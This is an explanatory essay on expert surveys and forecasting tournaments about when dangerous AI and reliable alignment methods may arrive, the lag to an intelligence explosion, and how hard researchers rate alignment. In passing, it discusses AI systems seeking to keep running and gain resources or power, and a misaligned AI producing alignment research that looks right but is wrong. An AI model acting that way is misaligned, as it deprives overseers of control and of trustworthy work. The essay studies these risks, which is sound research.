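# What Expert Surveys and Forecasting Tournaments Reveal About the Gap Between Dangerous AI and Aligned AI

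## The gap between dangerous AI and aligned AI, and who has been asked about it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its developers intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that look right, rather than writing their goals line by line, so a system ends up with whatever tendencies earned the reward. A customer-service system trained on customer satisfaction may learn to fix people's problems, or merely to tell people that it has fixed them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the worry as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a line that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues quote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), their paper on two large surveys of AI researchers.

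Misalignment is mostly a nuisance until a system can do serious harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or helping someone design a pathogen. People in the field call such skills dangerous capabilities, and a system can have them without matching humans at everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, identifies cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as areas where AI could pose serious risks while still falling short of general intelligence. Several leading AI companies already tie extra safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities.

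A good deal therefore depends on whether the dangerous systems arrive before the means of aligning them, and by how many years.

### Two dates and the years between them

The *capability date* is the time when a developer could first build an AI system able to cause a catastrophe. The *alignment date* is the time when methods exist that reliably make such a system pursue what its developers intend. *The gap* is the alignment date minus the capability date, in years. With invented dates, it can come out in three ways:

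| What happens | Capability date | Alignment date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment comes late | 2030 | 2036 | 6 years |
| Alignment comes early | 2030 | 2028 | −2 years |
| Alignment never comes | 2030 | never | infinite |

Suppose alignment comes late, as in the top row. In 2030 perhaps one company has the chips and the know-how to build a dangerous system, and its managers may decide to wait. By 2032 a rival has caught up and faces the same decision. By 2035 computing is cheaper, more of the methods are public, and a dozen organisations in several countries could build one. In any of those years, some developer may build or release an unaligned system. The world might get through a six-month gap because nobody happened to try, but that is hard to believe of a gap of sixty years. Even a small chance of disaster per year (the hazard rate) adds up over many years.

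The arrival of dangerous AI or of aligned AI will be hard to recognize when it happens. Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can show whether a system has the broad, real-world abilities that cause most concern. Alignment may be even harder to verify, because a method that has worked on every system so far could fail on a more capable one.

### Building a system, releasing it, and using the method

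Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when someone could build an AI system from the date when people widely use it, two dates that discussions of AI timelines often conflate. They add a later stage, when the technology visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. The delays between stages can be long or very short. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

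The date when AI comes into wide use is helpful for someone planning job retraining. It is a poor guide to when a catastrophe could happen, because a dangerous system could do its damage from inside the company that built it, before any customer used it. The capability date therefore refers to what a developer *could* build.

On the alignment side, too, knowing a method is different from using it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a reliable method in 2036 that doubles the cost of training, and one competitor adopts it while another does not. The alignment date is still 2036, even though the second competitor's system is unaligned. The gap covers only the years in which nobody could build dangerously capable AI safely even if they wanted to. The actual period of danger may start after the capability date if developers hold back, and it may last well past the alignment date if some of them skip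 the method. A negative gap is therefore good news, but it does not guarantee safety.

### Asking researchers

Nobody can know in advance when dangerous AI or aligned AI will arrive, so most of the evidence is opinion. It comes mainly from surveys of AI researchers, in which many people spend a few minutes on each question, and from forecasting tournaments, in which a much smaller group works for weeks or months and earns rewards for accuracy.

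The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that aims to answer "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence" (AI Impacts, 2024). Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace, who leads it, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that for the 2023 edition the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers, all those from six venues for whom it could find contact details. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, to avoid especially attracting people who were worried about it. About 15% (2,778 people) took part, each spending roughly 15 minutes on the survey.

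The survey's central concept is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents exclude tasks where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and they judge feasibility, not adoption. An HLMI date is therefore a forecast of what developers could build, which is what the capability date needs. But HLMI is a far higher bar than the ability to cause a catastrophe, since a machine might outclass every human hacker years before it can wire a house. An HLMI forecast is best read as a late estimate for dangerous systems, because they could well come earlier and it is hard to see how they could come much later.

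An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly than AI Impacts did, as machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, so its dates are for a different event. The median estimate for an even chance of such machines was around 2040 to 2050.

AI Impacts ran the ESPAI in 2016, in 2022 (with 738 respondents), and in 2023. The 2022 sample came from two machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues, whose authors held similar opinions. The questions hardly changed, so the answers can be compared over time. The combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, little more than a year later and after the launch of ChatGPT, that date moved to 2047, with a 10% chance of HLMI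 by 2027.

ESPAI also had a 2024 edition, but its results seem never to have appeared. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, and in June 2026 Grace's FAQ still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". The newest public ESPAI answers are therefore three years old.

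Grace and colleagues are modest about what their respondents know. The respondents are experts in AI research with no special training in forecasting, and no one expects them to form a considered view of the next fifty years in fifteen minutes. The survey does a good job of recording what a large part of the field believes.

### Rewarding accuracy

Forecasting tournaments grew out of work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others on who predicts well. Participants give probabilities for events with a clear outcome, and organisers score them once the outcome is known. A common penalty is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49. The rule rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes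 the chance is q but reports p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

A *superforecaster* is a person with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The questions about AI reach decades ahead, well beyond that 300-day range.

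If a forecasting question resolves in 2100, no participant will live to collect the prize or learn from their mistakes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes *reciprocal scoring* to address this. Organisers randomly split proven forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast, so feedback comes within days. One objection is that this rewards people for matching each other rather than for being right. Karger and colleagues concede part of this objection, calling the method a silver standard that should be checked against real outcomes wherever possible. Reciprocal scoring will not reveal a blind spot that all the good forecasters share.

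The Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock as chief scientist, has applied these ideas to AI. Its *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on long-run dangers, including AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which fewer than two hundred superforecasters and experts argued over such risks for months. Since 2025 it has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is between a survey and a tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that LEAP puts questions every month to computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Superforecasters answer too, and many of the questions will resolve soon enough to score.

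### What a group's median is

Nearly all of this work reports medians. The median is the middle answer when everyone's answers are sorted from lowest to highest, so a few extreme answers can't move it far.

The median can also be mistaken for a view that most respondents share. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, was 5%, but the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. In principle, the median can be far less representative than this. If 49 people say 0%, two say 5% and 49 say 50%, the median is 5%, though only two of the hundred gave that answer.

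With dates there is a further step. AI Impacts collects three points from each respondent, for instance the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and fits a smooth curve F(t) through them, the probability of HLMI by year t. It then averages the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline year, 2047, is when this average reaches 50%. The spread of the averaged curve reflects both how unsure each person is and how much they disagree with one another. If half the field were certain of 2035 and the other half were certain of 2080, the average would look uncertain even though every individual was sure.

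This matters a great deal for the gap, because the tempting move is to take a median capability date from one place and a median alignment date from another and subtract. Here are three imaginary respondents:

| Respondent | Capability date | Alignment date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| B | 2045 | 2035 | −10 years |
| C | 2060 | 2090 | 30 years |
| Median | 2045 | 2040 | 10 years |

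Two of the three people expect alignment to arrive after dangerous AI, and the median gap is 10 years. Subtracting the median dates instead gives −5 years, which wrongly suggests that they expect alignment first. To learn what people think about the gap, researchers have to ask each person about both dates or about the gap itself.

### Questions asked one at a time

The main surveys do not ask directly about the gap between dangerous AI and aligned AI. AI Impacts asked separate questions about when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, how hard Stuart Russell's alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI, and how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. It did not ask when alignment would be solved. Analysts cannot fully make up for this by matching each person's answers, because AI Impacts showed most questions to only a random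 5% to 50% of respondents.

LEAP also asked about timelines and catastrophe separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. The definition requires a commercially available system, so these dates already include some deployment. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next wave, which asked about catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts link speed to danger but don't show how many dangerous years the experts had in mind, since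 a 10% total could come from a single year or from ten years at about 1% each.

Two researchers could both expect HLMI in 2047, call alignment harder than other problems in AI, and put the chance of extinction at 10%. One might expect a solution to alignment in 2050 and fear the three years before it. The other might expect no solution ever, but trust governments to stop almost everyone from building HLMI. They would give the same answers on the questionnaire, even though the first expects a three-year gap between dangerous AI and aligned AI and the second expects the gap never to close.

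## How quickly AI researchers expect progress to accelerate after human-level AI

A machine that can do every human task can also do AI research. A company could run thousands of copies of it, have them design a better system, and then have that system design the next one. An *intelligence explosion* is this kind of feedback loop, in which AI that does research speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI.

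The speed of such a loop matters for alignment because a method that works on a human-level system may fail on a much stronger one. If the stronger system arrives forty years later, researchers can use that time to study the human-level system and improve their methods, but if it arrives after eighteen months, they will barely have finished their first round of experiments.

### What AI Impacts asked

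AI Impacts has asked researchers three questions about how quickly progress would accelerate after human-level AI, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording. In 2023, each participant saw only one of the three questions, so between 280 and 300 people answered each.

For the *speed-up question*, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that machine intelligence would make technology improve dramatically faster worldwide (for example, ten times as fast) within two years and within thirty years of that point.

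The *superintelligence question* used the same assumption and two periods. Respondents estimated the chance of machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions, where "vastly better" could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

For the *argument question*, respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast over less than five years. They then chose one of five probability bands for whether the argument was broadly correct. The question did not mention HLMI.

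AI Impacts had used the same wording in the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the median answers hardly changed:

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
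| Vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Intelligence explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but thought there was a substantial chance of one. This fairly describes the two-year answers. Over thirty years, though, the median respondent gave an 80% chance to something like a tenfold speed-up of all technology, which would be extraordinary even if it took a generation.

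Respondents also thought a dramatic speed-up was more likely than vastly superior AI over both periods. This may be because progress could accelerate through numbers alone. A million AI systems that matched ordinary human researchers and never tired would get a great deal of work done.

A commentary titled *AI Impacts Survey* rejects as absurd the 10% chance given to vastly superior AI within two years of HLMI. It argues that the probability should be close to 100% as soon as HLMI arrives, because HLMI by definition already beats humans at everything, and a machine built so differently from a person is unlikely to beat people by only a little.

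The objection is a good one for most professions, in which machines may be far ahead of people well before HLMI. But the survey question covers *all* professions, so the answer depends on the one where machines improve most slowly. A machine that is only slightly better than electricians, but beats people in every other profession, counts as HLMI without being vastly better at all professions. Respondents who read the question this way could reasonably give a low number, unlike those who thought mainly of intellectual work. The medians combine answers from both groups.

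### Why the answers stayed the same

Between 2016 and 2023, the ESPAI date for an even chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the expected pace afterwards barely changed. Researchers may have a settled view of how the feedback would work. Rounding may also be responsible, because people with little time for a question tend to type 10, 20 or 50, and the median of such answers can stay the same while many individual answers change. Responses to the argument question, for which the full spread of answers is public, suggest that opinion really was fairly stable. The share of respondents who gave the argument more than a 60% chance of being correct was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023.

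AI Impacts has released the delayed results of its December 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which replaces the 2023 survey as the newest public ESPAI data. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 as the new date for an even chance of HLMI, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. An earlier HLMI date brings forward whatever follows it, but it does not show whether researchers have also changed their minds about the interval between HLMI and much stronger systems, which the three explosion questions cover.

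The sample may also lean towards caution. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Those people may expect faster change. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their own products, so it isn't obvious which group to trust.

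### Turning the medians into a number of years

The timed questions give probabilities at two points, so the median responses show only that the *median lag*, the time after HLMI by which a speed-up is as likely as not, is between 2 and 30 years. A more precise estimate requires fitting a curve to those responses.

The simplest curve, with the same chance of a speed-up every year, cannot fit the answers. A 20% chance over the first two years is about 11% per year, but going from 20% to 80% over the next 28 years takes only about 5% per year. The answers therefore imply that a speed-up is most likely soon after HLMI, and that it may well take a long time if it doesn't come early.

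A Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the time until a part fails, allows for a yearly chance that rises or falls. It gives the probability of the event by time t as

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. When k is below 1, the yearly chance falls over time. Two points are enough to determine both numbers. For the speed-up question:

- k = ln[ln(1 − 0.8) / ln(1 − 0.2)] / ln(30/2) ≈ 0.73
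- s = 30 / [−ln(1 − 0.8)]^(1/k) ≈ 15.6 years
- median lag = s × (ln 2)^(1/k) ≈ 9.5 years

The same calculation with 10% and 60% gives a median lag of about 21 years for vastly better AI. The 2016 answers would give 30 years, because the median respondent that year put the probability at exactly 50% within 30 years.

The later period in the superintelligence question was 30 years, but the text of a 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues mistakenly gives it as 20. The table beside that text, the questionnaire, and the paper published in 2025 all have 30. Using 20 would give a median lag of about 15 years instead of 21.

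The choice of curve matters as well. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning ESPAI answers into a probability curve involves judgement calls, both in fitting a curve to each response and in combining the curves. The calculation here is cruder still, because it runs one curve through the group's medians and skips the individuals. Two other shapes pass through the same points just as well:

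| Curve through the 2023 medians | Median lag to a dramatic speed-up | Median lag to vastly better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale) | 8 years | 19 years |
| Weibull | 9.5 years | 21 years |
| Straight line between the two points | 16 years | 24 years |

A straight line is hard to believe because it drops abruptly from 10% per year to about 2% per year at the two-year mark, but the survey doesn't rule out something close to it. "Roughly a decade" for the speed-up and "roughly two decades" for vastly better AI are about as precise as these answers allow.

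Even those phrases can mislead someone planning for safety. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years, a figure taken directly from the survey rather than from a fitted curve. By that estimate, a government that counts on having a decade runs a 20% risk of having less than two years.

### Why the argument question gives a different answer

The argument question mentions a period of less than five years, so its answers can be roughly compared with the five-year point on the Weibull curve fitted to the speed-up question. The curve reaches about 35% at five years, while the median answer to the argument question was 41–60%. Researchers seem to find a fast explosion more likely when they read an argument for it than when they have to give probabilities by date.

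The difference is smaller than it looks. In 2023, 47% of respondents chose one of the two bands below 41–60%, so the median falls near the bottom of that band. If answers were spread evenly within the band, the median would be about 43%. The log-normal curve gives 39% at five years, so the choice of curve accounts for much of the remaining difference.

No individual contradicted themselves in 2023 either, because nobody answered both questions. Even someone who answered both could consistently have given different numbers. For example, they might think that the feedback would take four years once AI did nearly all research, but that companies and regulators would take a decade after HLMI to hand that research over. They would then accept the argument but expect no speed-up within five years of HLMI. Someone else might reject the argument because they think the feedback takes eight years,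 but still expect a dramatic speed-up soon after HLMI because they think the feedback begins long before machines can do every manual job.

Respondents judged whether the argument that feedback *could* make progress ten times as fast was *broadly* correct. That is also easier to agree with than a claim that the speed-up *will* happen by a given date.

The mismatch is therefore poor evidence that researchers are confused about intelligence explosions. AI Impacts never asked for the chance of an explosion within five years of human-level AI, and the mismatch is a good reason not to quote the 41–60% as that chance. The timed answers are a better guide to it, and they suggest roughly one in three.

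### An earlier poll and a later one

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent four groups of experts a short questionnaire that asked about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. The experts expected this step to take less than thirty years. The ESPAI medians for 2022 and 2023 also imply somewhat less than thirty years. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly than the ESPAI did, so one would expect their survey to give a longer wait.

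The rough answer was still a few decades at most after ten years of progress, with a stricter definition and a new pool of respondents. But the two surveys are not entirely independent, because AI Impacts modelled its direct question about the date of HLMI on Müller and Bostrom's, and both teams asked about the next step as something that follows human-level AI.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much smaller pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters on how progress might accelerate. It covered only progress in AI, and it used calendar dates instead of counting time from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

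The pilot measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

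Fitting six years of growth in effective compute into two is a threefold acceleration, but because growth compounds, the yearly growth factor is cubed rather than tripled. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, six years of growth multiply it by g⁶, and reaching that in two years requires a yearly factor of g³. With a hypothetical g of 10, effective compute would grow a thousandfold each year instead of tenfold.

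The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. The two groups had disagreed partly about whether AI would become that capable, and much less about what would follow if it did.

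The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They evidently saw a large difference between an AI that does a month-long project well and one that can take over the job. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even under this condition. Both groups doubted that the supply of physical computing power would accelerate much, and they expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made to models after their main training.

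The two groups disagreed widely about the consequences for society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, and most of the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they thought physical limits and human intervention would hold back the effects.

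A study of eighteen people cannot settle much, and METR describes the results as only suggestive. All eight experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends, which is unusual among AI researchers, and on several questions the participants differed by factors of a thousand or more. The experts' 20% also doesn't confirm the ESPAI's 20% for a speed-up within two years of HLMI, because the experts' figure is for AI progress becoming three times as fast before 2029, whereas the ESPAI's is for all technology becoming perhaps ten times as fast after a milestone with no fixed date.

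### How much AI research AI already does

The explosion argument starts from AI systems that do *nearly all* research and development, because the tasks that only people can do limit the overall speed-up. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work instantly, and people take as long as before to do the rest. The whole job then takes 1 − *a* of its former time, so it goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating half the work only doubles the speed, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90%.

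The best public measure of this share comes from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers AI research at one company, whereas the argument is about research and development in general. By this measure, the premise is still far from true, but much closer than it was in February.

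In the simple calculation, a 26% share would make research about 1.35 times as fast, but the real effect seems to be larger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a report that METR released on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. This is compatible with the 26% share because AI can also help with work that people lead, and it can run extra experiments that nobody would have had time for.

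Outsiders cannot check the doubling because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. McCandlish accepted many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A sceptic of intelligence explosions complained that too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, which worries some critics.

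Even with those doubts, the report makes the superforecasters' 8% in the 2025 pilot look low. That was the probability they gave to a threefold acceleration before 2029. AI-assisted research has already produced some acceleration, which METR now puts at roughly twofold at a leading company in 2026. Still, faster gains on tests are not the same as faster growth in effective compute, and a threefold acceleration may be much harder to reach than a twofold one.

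The acceleration of AI research has also begun before HLMI, which complicates the ESPAI questions, because they asked respondents to imagine HLMI arriving first and then say how soon progress would take off. If AI research speeds up for years beforehand, much of the acceleration may be over by the time machines can do every human task. Progress could then take off very soon after HLMI, or before it. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, as now expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027, fifteen years before the latest ESPAI date for an even chance of HLMI. Few people expect it that soon, but it is coherent to expect an intelligence explosion before HLMI.

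### What the lag means for alignment

The fitted lags of roughly one and two decades measure the time between two levels of capability, from HLMI to either faster progress or vastly better machines. They don't measure the gap between dangerous AI and aligned AI, which ends at the alignment date, because none of the three ESPAI explosion questions mentions alignment.

The lag limits how long researchers can work with human-level systems before much stronger ones become possible. Whether that is long enough depends on how much alignment research is left to do and whether AI speeds up that research along with everything else.

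Suppose that when HLMI arrives, alignment still needs a certain amount of research, measured in years at the pace of that time. Progress continues at that pace until the explosion, and then both alignment and capability research become ten times as fast. All the numbers in this example are invented except the 9.5-year lag:

| Alignment research left at HLMI | Alignment solved if the explosion comes after 2 years | Alignment solved if the explosion comes after 9.5 years |
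|---|---|---|
| 5 years' worth | 2.3 years after HLMI | 5 years after HLMI |
| 30 years' worth | 4.8 years after HLMI | 11.6 years after HLMI |

The early explosion brings the alignment solution sooner in both rows, but that does not make it safer. With 30 years' worth of alignment research left, the early explosion is followed by 2.8 years in which capabilities advance ten times as fast as before and nobody can yet align the results. Developers would make 28 years' worth of progress in that period, compared with about 20 in the equivalent period after the later explosion. With only five years' worth of research left, the later explosion does not begin until alignment is solved, while the early one still allows three years' worth of unaligned progress.

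The example also assumes that alignment research would speed up as much as capability research, which is optimistic. Developers can often measure whether a system has become more capable, but a misaligned AI might produce alignment research that looks right but is wrong. If people had to check every step at their old pace, 30 years' worth of alignment work would still take 30 years, no matter how soon the explosion came.

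## How hard AI researchers think alignment is

The danger of a fast intelligence explosion depends on how much alignment research remains when it begins. No ESPAI question measures this. The closest evidence is researchers' ratings of how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, 57% rated it harder or much harder.

### The problem that respondents rated

Respondents first read a passage that Stuart Russell wrote in 2014. Russell worries that machines will become very good at making decisions, not that they will become conscious. A good decision here is one that scores highly on the machine's own measure of success, its *utility function*. That function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He writes that any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

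The passage then explains why leaving something out of the objective can do so much damage. If the world has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, a system that optimizes the objective will often push the others to extreme values, because they don't affect the objective. For example, software might schedule a delivery driver's day, with *d* hours of driving and *r* hours of rest, so that *d* + *r* = 24. If its objective is the number of parcels delivered, which depends only on *d*, the best schedule has 24 hours of driving and no rest. Here *n* is 2 and *k* is 1, and adding rest to the objective solves the problem, but a system that acts in the wider world affects far more variables than anyone could list.

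Russell's problem differs slightly from the one that defines the alignment date. Matching "the values of the human race" is harder than doing what a developer intends, so a respondent might call the problem hard mainly because people disagree about values. But the passage concerns a badly chosen objective and leaves out the possibility that a trained system may pick up a goal that nobody chose.

### Importance, value and difficulty

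After the passage, AI Impacts asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it is compared with them. Around 1,300 people answered each question in 2023. The questions had the same wording in all three surveys, and the 2016 figures come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

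| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| | Not important | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Value of working on it today | Much more valuable | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| | More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
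| | As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Difficulty | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| | Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |

The large changes came between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who rated alignment harder or much harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%, and the share who thought it less valuable to work on fell from 63% to 40%. The 2016 survey had only 352 respondents, but shifts of this size are hard to attribute to chance.

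However, they don't show that individual researchers changed their minds. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so most had not yet started working in it in 2016. Newcomers with different views may account for much of the change.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their HLMI forecast forward by 13 years, but the share who called alignment harder or much harder stayed at 57%. Concern may have grown since then. Portfolio reports that the median probability of AI causing human extinction or a similar loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the December 2024 survey. Researchers may have raised their estimates because they expect dangerous systems sooner or trust the developers less, rather than because they think alignment is harder.

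Most of the people giving these ratings were not alignment specialists. In 2023, only about 10% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, according to AI Impacts. They know a great deal about the other problems in AI, but comparing alignment with those problems also requires knowing about alignment.

### Why an important problem might not be more valuable to work on

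Grace and colleagues' summary of the 2023 answers is that participants saw alignment as important and difficult, but not as more valuable to work on than other problems. Participants were evenly split on its value, with 31% rating alignment work more valuable than other AI research and 30% less valuable.

The summary describes respondents as a group and may fit very few of them individually. In 2023, 54% called the problem at least very important, 57% called it harder than other problems, and 69% did not think it more valuable to work on. The share holding all three views could be anywhere from zero to 54%. It would be zero if everyone who found the problem both very important and harder than others also thought it more valuable to work on. AI Impacts has released the anonymized individual answers, so anyone could count the actual share.

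Respondents who do hold all three views might have different reasons. Some may expect the problem to become easier later. An engineer in 1850 who wanted to prevent airliner crashes had no airliners to study, and alignment researchers may likewise make faster progress once they can experiment on the systems they worry about. Alignment could then be solved soon after those systems arrive, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent harm.

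Some evidence suggests that researchers were thinking about how far away HLMI was. In 2016, AI Impacts asked what people who worry about AI misunderstand, and 74 respondents described a misunderstanding. The most common answer, from 18% of them, was that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. If distance makes alignment work less valuable, researchers should value the work more as HLMI approaches, and they did. From 2016 to 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 24, and the share who thought alignment less valuable to work on fell from 63% to 30%. But most of the drop in that share had happened by 2022, when the expected wait was still about 38 years, so something else must have contributed.

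Other respondents may see no promising way to work on alignment. The online commentary *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* calls it crazy not to place alignment among the field's most important problems. A reply on the same page argues that a problem's importance depends less on its consequences than on having "a reasonable attack". Researchers who agree could expect alignment to come very late or never. But this view does not fully explain the trend, because researchers rated alignment both much harder and more valuable to work on in 2022 than in 2016. A problem can become more approachable while looking harder, for example when researchers finally have systems that exhibit it.

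A researcher could also think that alignment matters but that developers will solve it anyway, because customers won't pay for systems that do the wrong thing. "As valuable", the most common answer in 2023, may be high praise from someone who has spent a career on one of the other problems.

The ESPAI questions cannot separate these explanations because they never ask for reasons. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, has a better design. It asked experts to rate 105 research areas separately on importance and *tractability*, meaning how feasible progress is. Multiplying the two ratings gives a measure of an area's promise. On a scale from 1 to 5, a vital area with no known approach would score 5 × 1, the same as a trivial area that anyone could finish, at 1 × 5. The ESPAI question on value leaves respondents to combine importance and tractability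 themselves and records only the result. To find the people who are waiting for alignment to get easier, a survey would also have to ask how valuable the work will be in ten or twenty years.

### Power-seeking, honest explanations and safety research

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked roughly 650 people how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043. Of those asked, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% said the same about frequently surprising humans. Both traits fit Russell's warning, but harmless systems can have them too, such as a chess program that finds a brilliant move.

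Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median estimate was below 50%. This seems to conflict with Russell's argument that any sufficiently capable system will seek resources. Respondents may have doubted that systems would be capable enough by 2043, four years before their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, or they may have expected developers to have trained the tendency out by then. These explanations have opposite implications for the gap between dangerous AI and aligned AI, because the first is pessimism about capabilities and the second is optimism about alignment.

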